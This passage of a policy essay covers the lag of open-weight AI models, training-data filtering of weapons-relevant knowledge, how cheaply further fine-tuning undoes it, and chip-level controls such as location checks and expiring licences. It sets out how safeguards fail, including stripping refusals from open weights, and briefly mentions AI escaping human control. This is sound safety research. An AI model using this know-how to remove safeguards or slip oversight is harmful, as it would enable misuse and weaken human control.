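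For example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5. Allowing for error, Epoch puts Kimi's score between about 148 and 159, so the lag for any single model is uncertain.

The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an overall lag of three months, but its *Open-weight models* (October 2026) gave 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities. Using a different general index, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Four months is a reasonable overall figure, but someone planning defences against hacking may have somewhat longer.

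### What society can do with the time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She distinguishes between restricting the most advanced models at any given time and restricting a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a dangerous virus. The cost of training the most advanced model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing an older model's abilities falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

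Permanent restrictions on a fixed capability would therefore have to cover more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons require enriched uranium. Model weights don't depend on any equivalent material, though training and running models requires chips.

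Toner would use the delay to prepare for misuse. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and help operators of power grids and other infrastructure improve their security. She supports keeping the newest models private for a while, because this lengthens the delay, and forecasting dangerous capabilities so that preparation can start sooner. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that adaptation was needed alongside changes to the models.

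Her distinction also shows why old models may not become less dangerous as newer ones appear. In computer security, defenders with a newer model may find and fix weaknesses before attackers with an older one can use them. But an old model that could help someone make a virus can still do so, and it becomes less dangerous only if vaccines, screening or other defences have improved.

Four months is very little time for most of these defences. Florida needed about a decade after Hurricane Andrew to bring in a statewide building code, and even the Montreal Protocol's quick adjustments take six months to bind its members. The buffer can be longer than the lag if people see a capability coming before any model has it. Toner accepts that it may still be too short, especially if AI advances very fast. She is also less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control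 than against people who misuse AI.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

If adaptation takes years, a safeguard that survives release would be valuable even if it only delayed misuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that has never learned hazardous material resists tampering better than one trained to suppress it. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about weapons-relevant biology. As a precaution, they measured "proxy" knowledge, which is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself.

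Their filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist. In the strictest version, they discarded every flagged document, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 percent in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless, so that the model lost less ordinary biology. The two-step process used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

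The researchers first had to fix their test, because a model could score 46 percent on the original multiple-choice questions just by choosing the longest answer. They removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version that did not show the choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge and reasoning.

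The researchers tested the filtered models by training them further on the kind of material that had been filtered out of the original training data. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred training steps (updates to the weights), and often much sooner. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best post-training methods in the comparison.

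They also trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia text. This quickly weakened circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles how a model processes harmful material, but had no effect on filtering. Companies often train open-weight models on their own documents, which could unintentionally remove a safeguard that breaks under harmless training.

### What filtering cannot prevent

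A filtered model can still use hazardous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models answered them well when given a passage containing each answer. Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using such passages, so filtering and circuit breaking worked better together. However, no combination withstood both further training and supplied information.

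This matters more as models become able to search the web, but the researchers point out that if a search finds the information easily, a person could find it without the model. Filtering is most useful against knowledge that is hard to find or understand, and less useful when the model mainly explains a document the user already has.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique, and that those facts come from a small share of documents, whereas it can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests from almost anywhere. Hacking knowledge may be hard to filter out because hacking draws on the same programming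 knowledge that customers pay for.

### How later experiments changed the picture

Other groups have since confirmed that filtering can be selective. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that removing material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data lowered a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's score above chance, without a significant loss on other tests. The paper did not test how easily further training could reverse this.

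Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Restoring the knowledge took 13 times as much further training after token filtering as after a leading unlearning method.

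They also found that a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows little about. After refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and hardly ever refused ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents did worse because it refused medical and ordinary requests at similar rates.

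*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging result. These models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, and biologists use them to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse on viral proteins and barely changed their performance on others. But further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights.

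Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, since one long training run took about ten hours on a single chip that rents for about $5 an hour. This is compatible with the original finding, because undoing a very weak safeguard costs so little that ten times as much is still a small amount. The estimate is for someone who already has suitable data and knows how to train a model.

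The data may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues said that 10,000 steps was not a large amount, and that collecting good material could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. For protein models this obstacle is small, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Controls on the data could still help with future discoveries, since the protein models learned little from other virus families about a family left out of their training data. But a dataset is as easy to copy as a model, so once someone has compiled one, others may not have to pay to make their own.

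In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering by adjusting the model at regular intervals during pretraining to make it worse at predicting some of the medical text they had removed. The table shows how many tokens of medical text it then took for each model to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
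|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did, and the advantage grew with model size. But Glarou and Jaggi had trained that model on about 20 billion tokens, or about 20 per weight, and reversing the safeguard took only about one ten-thousandth as much text. On medical questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering had also disappeared by the end of a longer test.

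All the models in these experiments were much smaller than those companies now release, and it is unclear how the results would change with size. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their original training to recover, while Rathi and Radford found that they needed a smaller one. Several of the tests also used medical knowledge as a substitute for dangerous knowledge.

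A more durable filter would also be more useful to a censor. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that the same techniques could keep historical events or political viewpoints out of a model. If developers made filtering very hard to reverse, users would find it just as hard to restore facts that a government wanted left out.

### Whether usefulness depends on safety

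A safeguard would last better if removing it damaged the model, as leaded petrol damaged a catalytic converter. Training a model to follow instructions looks like a promising place to find such a link. Rathi and Radford describe how pretraining gives a model most of its abilities and post-training makes them usable. Without post-training, a model asked a question may continue the text with more questions. Customers want this training, so a developer has no reason to leave it out.

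Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests at the same stage of training as they teach them to follow instructions, and with similar methods. Someone who holds the weights can still remove the refusals and keep a model that follows instructions. Its skill at following instructions then makes it more dangerous, because it carries out harmful requests as competently as any others.

Some users would pay to have a model's refusals removed, and not all of them mean harm. A security tester, for example, may need to know how an attack works when the model will not explain it. Refusals in open-weight models resemble the emission controls on a diesel pickup, because removing them can benefit the user, costs little and is hard for others to detect.

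Filtering the training data gives most users less reason to tamper with the safeguard. Someone who uses a model to write software gains nothing by restoring its knowledge of viruses, much as a homeowner gains nothing by taking the steel straps off a roof. Filtering also costs the developer little. But someone who wants the missing knowledge can restore it with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. In one of the mid-sized protein models, closing an error gap of 0.36 to 0.44 on viral proteins increased the error on other proteins by only 0.011 to 0.026.

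Developers can reduce the demand for removing a safeguard by giving trusted users another way to get the knowledge it blocks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could let approved researchers connect it to a database of sensitive material. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training method that confines sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model, so the developer can offer one version with it and one without. Both arrangements depend on the developer keeping control of the database or the complete version.

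Hosting is the closest AI equivalent to the link between converters and unleaded petrol. Customers choose hosted models because they are usually the most capable and because somebody else runs the computers, and the company's filters come with the service. To escape the filters, a customer has to use an open-weight model that is about four months behind. That gap matters to a business that needs the best model available, but hardly matters to someone who wants one capability that an open-weight model already has. Such a person also needs enough chips to run the model, or a company willing to rent them out.

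## Whether safeguards can be built into AI chips

Chips can't be copied the way a model's weights can, and training a leading model takes a great many of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s as a typical number. High-end AI chips still made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules could cover them without affecting phones and cars. Very few companies design or manufacture these chips. Nvidia dominates their design, and TSMC in Taiwan made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

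A government could get a safeguard into nearly every new AI chip by persuading or compelling these companies to add it. Researchers call such a safeguard a hardware-enabled mechanism. It is a function in or attached to the chip that reports, proves or restricts how or where the chip is used. Some need only new software, because the chips already have suitable security features.

A single escape also does less harm with chips than with weights, because one altered copy of a model can supply everyone, while a smuggled chip adds only one chip's worth of computing. If a safeguard covers a million chips and 1 percent escape, whoever gets them has 10,000, or about a tenth of what a leading developer uses. A safeguard meant to limit large-scale training can therefore tolerate some leakage. It does little to stop someone from running an existing open-weight model, which takes far fewer chips.

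### Measuring where a chip is

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but exporters do not know where the chips go after delivery. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, partly through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

GPS is little help in locating chips, because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Most proposals instead measure how long a chip takes to reply to a "landmark" server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back.

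No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives after *t* seconds, the signal has gone to the chip and back in that time, so the chip's distance *d* from the server must satisfy

*d* ≤ *c* · *t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 1 millisecond means the chip is at most 150 km away. Suppose an exporter sold a chip to a data centre in Singapore, and a server there gets a reply in 2 milliseconds. The chip is then within 300 km. It can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

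The real distance is usually well below this limit, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem nearer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is where it should be, while a slow or missing reply may mean only that the network is congested or the machine is switched off.

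The calculation also assumes that the secret key has never left the chip. If somebody extracted the key, another computer at the approved site could answer quickly while the chip was in a different country. The speed of light limits how far away the key can be, but only the chip's design ties the key to the chip. Forwarding the server's message to a distant chip would not help a smuggler, because the extra distance would delay the reply. Inspectors also have to trust the landmark server's clock and its recorded position.

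AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research finding that fewer than 500 landmark servers would locate chips with good accuracy worldwide. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged a software version feasible and relatively cheap. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), the most thorough recent assessment, is more guarded, calling the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and arguing that the method's shortcomings have had too little attention.

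One shortcoming is precision. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not a data centre from a warehouse across town, and not always Singapore from the Malaysian city over the bridge.

CSET therefore sees delay checks mainly as a way to generate leads for physical inspections and raise smugglers' costs. It recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise a chip could pass to a buyer who was never told to report.

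Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative that does not rely on distance, in which systems regularly check whether their neighbours are still present. This is less intrusive because it shows only that the machines are together. But the machines would still pass the check if someone moved the whole group at once.

Neither method shows who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing from a data centre in Malaysia without importing anything, and every chip there will be at the location listed on its export licence.

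### Checking a chip's software

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity or the software it runs. Nvidia already offers it on its two latest generations of data-centre chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A program on the owner's server collects measurements of the chip's built-in software and settings, and the chip signs them with a certificate that Nvidia can trace back to itself. Daily or on demand, Nvidia's checking service compares the measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail.

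Passing the check shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered the software the check covers, but not whether the owner is training a medical model or a weapon. To prove facts about the work itself, such as which data went into a model, developers would need a secure area of the chip where even the machine's owner can't interfere with the program. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that current AI chips have such areas, but that in the systems reviewed they did not yet work across many chips at once, while leading models train on thousands. Researchers have also repeatedly broken the security of similar areas in ordinary processors.

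Nvidia both sells the chips and decides whether they pass. A regulator that relied on this service would have to trust Nvidia, much as a building department would have to trust builders if it let them sign their own inspection reports.

### Counting computation and limiting connections

A usage meter would count the calculations a chip performs, so that a regulator could check whether a developer had crossed a legal threshold. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Regulators currently rely on developers to report the figure.

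A single chip's meter would not show whether a developer had crossed the threshold. If a developer uses 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, together they reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days, but each chip's meter records only 10^21. The regulator has to know which chips were used on the same model and add up their counts without counting anything twice. A developer may also stay below the threshold by improving somebody else's finished model or by using methods that need fewer operations.

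The H100 chip already has counters for its operations and its traffic with other chips, according to Ansari's account of a report from RAND, an American research institute. But engineers designed these counters to find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's software, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) is a proposal by James Petrie and colleagues for a stronger way to measure how AI chips are used. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit with the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and monitor every instruction and data transfer. It could record how much computing a developer used and on what data, and destroy its secret keys if someone opened the enclosure. The designers say they are confident that some version is feasible, but they also say early versions may have to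 compromise on security. Nobody has yet published how much routing all the chip's traffic through another processor would slow it down.

An earlier design by Petrie would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the AI chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. But without an enclosure around the blocks, an attacker who has the chip could physically access each one directly.

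A manufacturer could limit how many chips work together instead of counting their calculations. Training a large model requires chips to exchange data constantly, so one proposal would hold the exchange below 1 gigabyte a second outside an approved group of chips. RAND's version, called a "Fixed Set", would allow fast connections only among chips the manufacturer had authorised in advance. The restriction would not require anyone to monitor what the chips calculate.

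This mechanism depends on how people train models, and that is changing. Companies have trained models of up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents, at ordinary internet speeds. These are much smaller than leading models, so the limit might still slow the largest projects. But nobody has worked out a speed that would block those projects without hampering weather forecasters and other legitimate users.

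### Licences that expire

The most powerful mechanism would stop a chip from working properly unless someone renewed its licence. In RAND's "offline licensing" scheme, the chip checks a signed file and falls to 1 percent of its normal performance once the file expires. A government that learned a chip had been smuggled could then decline to renew its licence. Intel On Demand, a commercial precedent, keeps some features of Intel's server chips locked until the customer pays for them.

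The chip itself would check the licence, but whoever signs the licences would decide whether the chip can run. The safeguard would fail if an attacker stole the signing key or defeated the check. An ordinary outage of the issuer's computers could also cause great harm if hospitals or power companies lost the use of their chips.

Unlike the steel in a building's walls, an expiring licence works only while its issuer is willing to enforce it. The licence looks like an extreme form of immediate lock-in, because the restriction applies unless somebody acts. However, the hardware enforces only what the issuer decides, so a new government could end the safeguard in a day by issuing every chip a permanent licence, without changing the hardware.

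### What exists and what would need new chips

Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. The currently deployable mechanisms need no new function in the chip and include cloud companies' billing records, electricity monitoring, inspections and export controls. Ansari based the ratings on published literature, not tests on chips, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

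| Mechanism | What current chips or software offer | What is missing | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Identity keys and software that measures delay | Strong resistance to physical tampering | Near-term in software; research needed for secure hardware |
| Attestation | Signed reports on software and settings | Proof about the work of a whole cluster | Research needed |
| Usage metering | Counters for finding faults | Counters the owner can't alter | Research needed |
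| Connection limits | Fast links within a group of chips | The restriction itself | Speculative |
| Expiring licences | Secure start-up, and paid feature locks from Intel | A licence check that resists attack | Research needed; speculative politically |

The mechanisms that a treaty between rival governments would need most are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, followed by four years for the new chips to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total.

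Ansari also argues that designers aim too high if they try to make chips impossible to tamper with. International nuclear inspectors rely on site visits and on seals that show when somebody has broken them, rather than on perfect seals. A similar standard for chips would be easier to meet, though it works only where inspectors can get in.

### The Chip Security Act and the export rules

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December 2026, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act is not yet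 law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The Act tells the Commerce Department what to achieve but lets it choose the method. The committee's text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Delay checks or periodic audits at the customer's site would both qualify. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly argues that inspections should be unannounced so that owners can't move the evidence first. The department could also waive some requirements if they threatened American competitiveness.

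This flexibility lets officials replace a method that fails, but it also lets a department with little interest in the rule settle for paper inventories without repealing anything.

The export controls have already changed direction. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China. Another measure in the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block the more advanced Blackwell chips for at least 18 months.

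In November 2026 the Commerce Department also moved to restrict remote use of advanced chips. Its new rule requires a licence to export them to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which the department considers likely routes for diversion, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The rule is still interim, but Nvidia has asked Congress to write the remote-access rules into law.

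### Nvidia's own location software

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

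Nvidia's own product makes it hard to argue that this is infeasible. In December 2025 the company presented software, now called Fleet Intelligence, as an opt-in service that customers install themselves. According to TechRound, it estimates a chip's rough location from the delay in signals between the chip and Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use the software, so that American officials could verify where those companies' chips were.

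The software monitors more than 100,000 chips, about as many as one leading developer might use to train a model. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has announced no penalties. Nobody has yet shown how well the software works when a chip's owner tries to deceive it.

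Political pressure probably explains the timing of the announcement, which came the week Huang testified to Congress. Congress was looking into Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation for smuggling. A company can withdraw a policy it adopted under such pressure once attention moves elsewhere. Nvidia's requirement would become more durable if the Act passed and officials accepted the software as a way to comply, because dropping it would then mean finding another way to comply.

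### Backdoors, surveillance and control

Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden or reserved way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. Nvidia's concern is reasonable, since attackers may find any backdoor that a manufacturer reserves for a government. Foreign customers may also refuse to build important services on chips that the US government could turn off.

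Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a reply from supporters, says that the Act forbids mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch. But the clause it quotes says only that the Act "may not be construed as requiring" them. A company could still add one voluntarily, and a later Congress could require one.

Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would go further, requiring advanced chips to have operating licences and to verify them before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The present Act doesn't provide for remote control, but his plan gives some support to opponents who fear that location checks will lead to it.

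For location checks alone, supporters have the better argument. A server can estimate roughly where a chip is by timing its reply, which requires no control over the chip and reveals nothing about the data it processes. Nvidia says its software can't control the machines it runs on, and has published the code of the part that customers install, so they can check what it collects.

Mechanisms that inspect or restrict work are harder to justify. O'Gara and colleagues support research on them, but warn that they could help governments watch their citizens and suppress legitimate activity. Records of a company's training runs could also reveal trade secrets. A government that controls licences could refuse to renew them for a cloud provider that serves a newspaper critical of the government, or threaten to cut off another country during a trade dispute.

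The FlexHEG designers suggest that several governments could share control, so that certain operations would need approval from all or most of them. This would reduce the danger of abuse by any one government, but Ansari rates shared control over training as speculative. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

### Earlier restrictions in computing hardware

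In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but had government access built into the hardware. Two federal agencies would each hold part of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the parts to listen. Using the chip was voluntary, privacy groups campaigned against it, and manufacturers expected foreign customers to avoid it. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. Few people bought telephones with the chip, and the government gave up on it within about three years. Buyers could already get encryption without government access, so the chip offered them no additional benefit.

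Banknote detection in colour copiers has lasted much better. Many copiers detect patterns printed on banknotes and block copying, and central banks later supplied similar technology to makers of scanners, printers and image-editing software. Manufacturers adopted it mostly without a legal requirement, and it has been standard for decades. Its effect on counterfeiting is hard to measure because central banks were redesigning their notes over the same period. It has lasted because it costs little, sends no information to anyone, and blocks something that hardly any customer has an honest reason to do.

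Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining did not last as long. Miners were buying so many graphics cards to earn the currency Ethereum that too few were left for gamers. In February 2021 Nvidia introduced a card that mined Ethereum at about half its full speed. A few weeks later, the company accidentally removed the limit in a test version of its software. Miners earned more money the faster their cards ran, so there was demand for ways around the limiter, and by the middle of 2022 they could run the limited cards at full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

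The copiers and the graphics cards differed mostly in what their owners gained by defeating the restriction. A location check on AI chips would apply both to owners with little to gain and to owners with a lot to gain. An honest data centre in Malaysia has little more reason to disable the check than an office has to copy banknotes. A smuggler, like a cryptocurrency miner, has money at stake every day and may be able to pay experts to attack the chip. Abroad, the check also shares the Clipper chip's weakness, because it serves the American government and not the foreign customers who have to accept it.

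### What an owner would lose by removing it

An AI chip calculates just as well without a location check. Nvidia makes customers more willing to install its check by including it in Fleet Intelligence, free software that also provides things owners want, such as warnings of overheating and failing parts. But much of this monitoring comes from separate tools that anyone can use, so an owner could drop Fleet Intelligence and keep most of the benefit.

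Attestation more closely resembles the link between catalytic converters and unleaded petrol. Companies that rent computing power want proof that the cloud provider can't read their data or steal their models, and the chip's secret key makes that proof possible. An owner who damaged the key to escape a location check would also lose customers who insist on attestation. Encrypted connections between chips might work similarly. O'Gara and colleagues note that these connections could protect a model's weights from theft as well as verify the size of a cluster.

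That link protects the key but not the reports to the government. An owner could keep offering customers the secure features but stop answering the landmark server. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to withhold something valuable, such as software updates, repairs or the next delivery of chips, from owners who stop answering.

Access to new chips is probably the strongest of these inducements. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a supplier of Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped customers get export approval. Reliable location checks might let the United States relax its controls on countries that are neither allies nor adversaries, though O'Gara and colleagues caution that governments might demand extremely high confidence first. If the controls were relaxed, chip companies would gain sales from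 the safeguard and have a reason to defend it. The inducement would not work on smugglers who never expected to buy from Nvidia openly.

Safeguards in chips also depend on customers continuing to want American chips. A former congressman, writing in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), regrets voting in 1998 to regulate commercial satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules. He fears that the Chip Security Act will help Chinese chips in the same way, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

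The satellite case is a fair warning, but the Huawei figures are weaker evidence. They cover sales within China, where American controls already limit the competition, and they count chips rather than computing power. They can't show whether a data centre operator in Malaysia would give up Nvidia's chips to avoid a location check. That operator would have to weigh a mild intrusion against the cost of moving its software and staff to another system, as firms once weighed a better keyboard against their typists' familiarity with QWERTY. A remote off-switch would give the operator a much stronger reason to change supplier.

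The Act would cover all advanced American chips, so AMD could not attract customers by leaving the mechanism out, but Huawei could if it made enough competitive chips to export. Ansari warns that a few companies will control advanced manufacturing for only a limited time, perhaps about as long as the stronger mechanisms would take to develop. If a safeguard arrived after buyers had a good alternative, it would mostly restrict the owners who had chosen to accept it.

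## How quickly protected chips would replace unprotected ones

Once new AI chips include a safeguard, it could cover most of the world's AI computing power within a year. Building codes spread far more slowly because towns don't add houses as fast as AI companies are adding chips.

The formula used for building codes needs two rates, one for the growth of the stock and one for retirement. To measure growth, Epoch AI converts different chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that could perform the same number of operations per second. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world's stock tripled in 2025 by this measure, and that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of that year. Its other estimates are a little lower. In November 2026, *AI chips* gave growth of 2.6-fold in a year, and an older analysis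 of Nvidia's chips alone found 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. If additions kept growing at that pace, the total stock of computing capacity would eventually grow at the same rate.

Suppose the stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and existing chips retire at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year. If there are 100 units of computing power when protected chips start shipping, there will be 625 two years later. About 67 of the original units (100e^(−0.4)) will remain. The other 558 of the 625, or 89 percent, will be protected. The protected share passes half after about seven and a half months, compared with 46 years for the town in the building example.

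The protected share of computing power would rise mainly because the total is growing. Even if no chip ever retired, 84 percent of computing power would be protected after two years. This calculation applies only to mechanisms that need new hardware. A location check that runs in software can also run on chips already in use if their owners install it.

### Why estimates of a chip's life differ

Estimates of how long an AI chip lasts run from one year to nine, largely because people are measuring different events.

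Few chips break beyond repair. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) uses records from Delta, an American research cluster where operators replaced six cards in all. The replacement rate was 0.36 percent a year for Nvidia's A100 and 0.82 percent for the newer H100. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements, so it could easily be too high or too low. The often-quoted failure rate of 9 percent a year, from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, counts interruptions to the job, many of which a restart fixes.

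Faults are still expensive for operators, even when the chip survives. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) studied errors on the Delta supercomputer and projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cope with them. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. Repaired machines return to service, so a high failure rate does not mean a high retirement rate.

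Cloud companies keep chips for much longer than headlines about chip failures suggest. Zeoli reports that Google's cloud withdrew the P100 nine years after its launch and Microsoft's withdrew the V100 after eight, and that neither company did so because the chips had stopped working. Both periods are counted from the design's launch, so a chip installed two years after launch was in service for two years less.

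Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the chips' useful life at one to three years, citing both wear and rapid obsolescence. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* attributes the same range to an anonymous AI architect at Google, but also quotes a named Google executive who says the company's seven- and eight-year-old chips are still fully in use. Google has an interest in making its chips look durable, but the withdrawal dates from cloud companies also suggest long useful lives.

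Part of the disagreement is about economics. Fortune (2026) describes an asset as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers the purchase price, running costs and the cost of capital. A chip could reach that point in three years and still be worth running, because its owner has already paid for it and only has to cover electricity and upkeep. The hourly price of chip time rose about 30 percent in early 2026, which gave owners another reason to keep old chips running.

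A chip's accounting life can differ from the time it stays in use, because a company can keep using a chip after writing it off, or sell it to somebody else. Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected life, so assuming a longer life raises reported profits. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. Alphabet and Microsoft both lengthened the accounting lives of their servers from four years to six (The Jakarta Post, *AI could end Wall Street’s EPS obsession*, 2026). In 2025, Amazon shortened the lives of some of its servers from six years to five (Usvyatsky, *Amazon revises server lifespan amid AI shift, impacting 2025 earnings*, 2025). The investor Michael Burry thinks the large companies' estimates are far too long, but Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*,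 is not persuaded that they are unreasonable.

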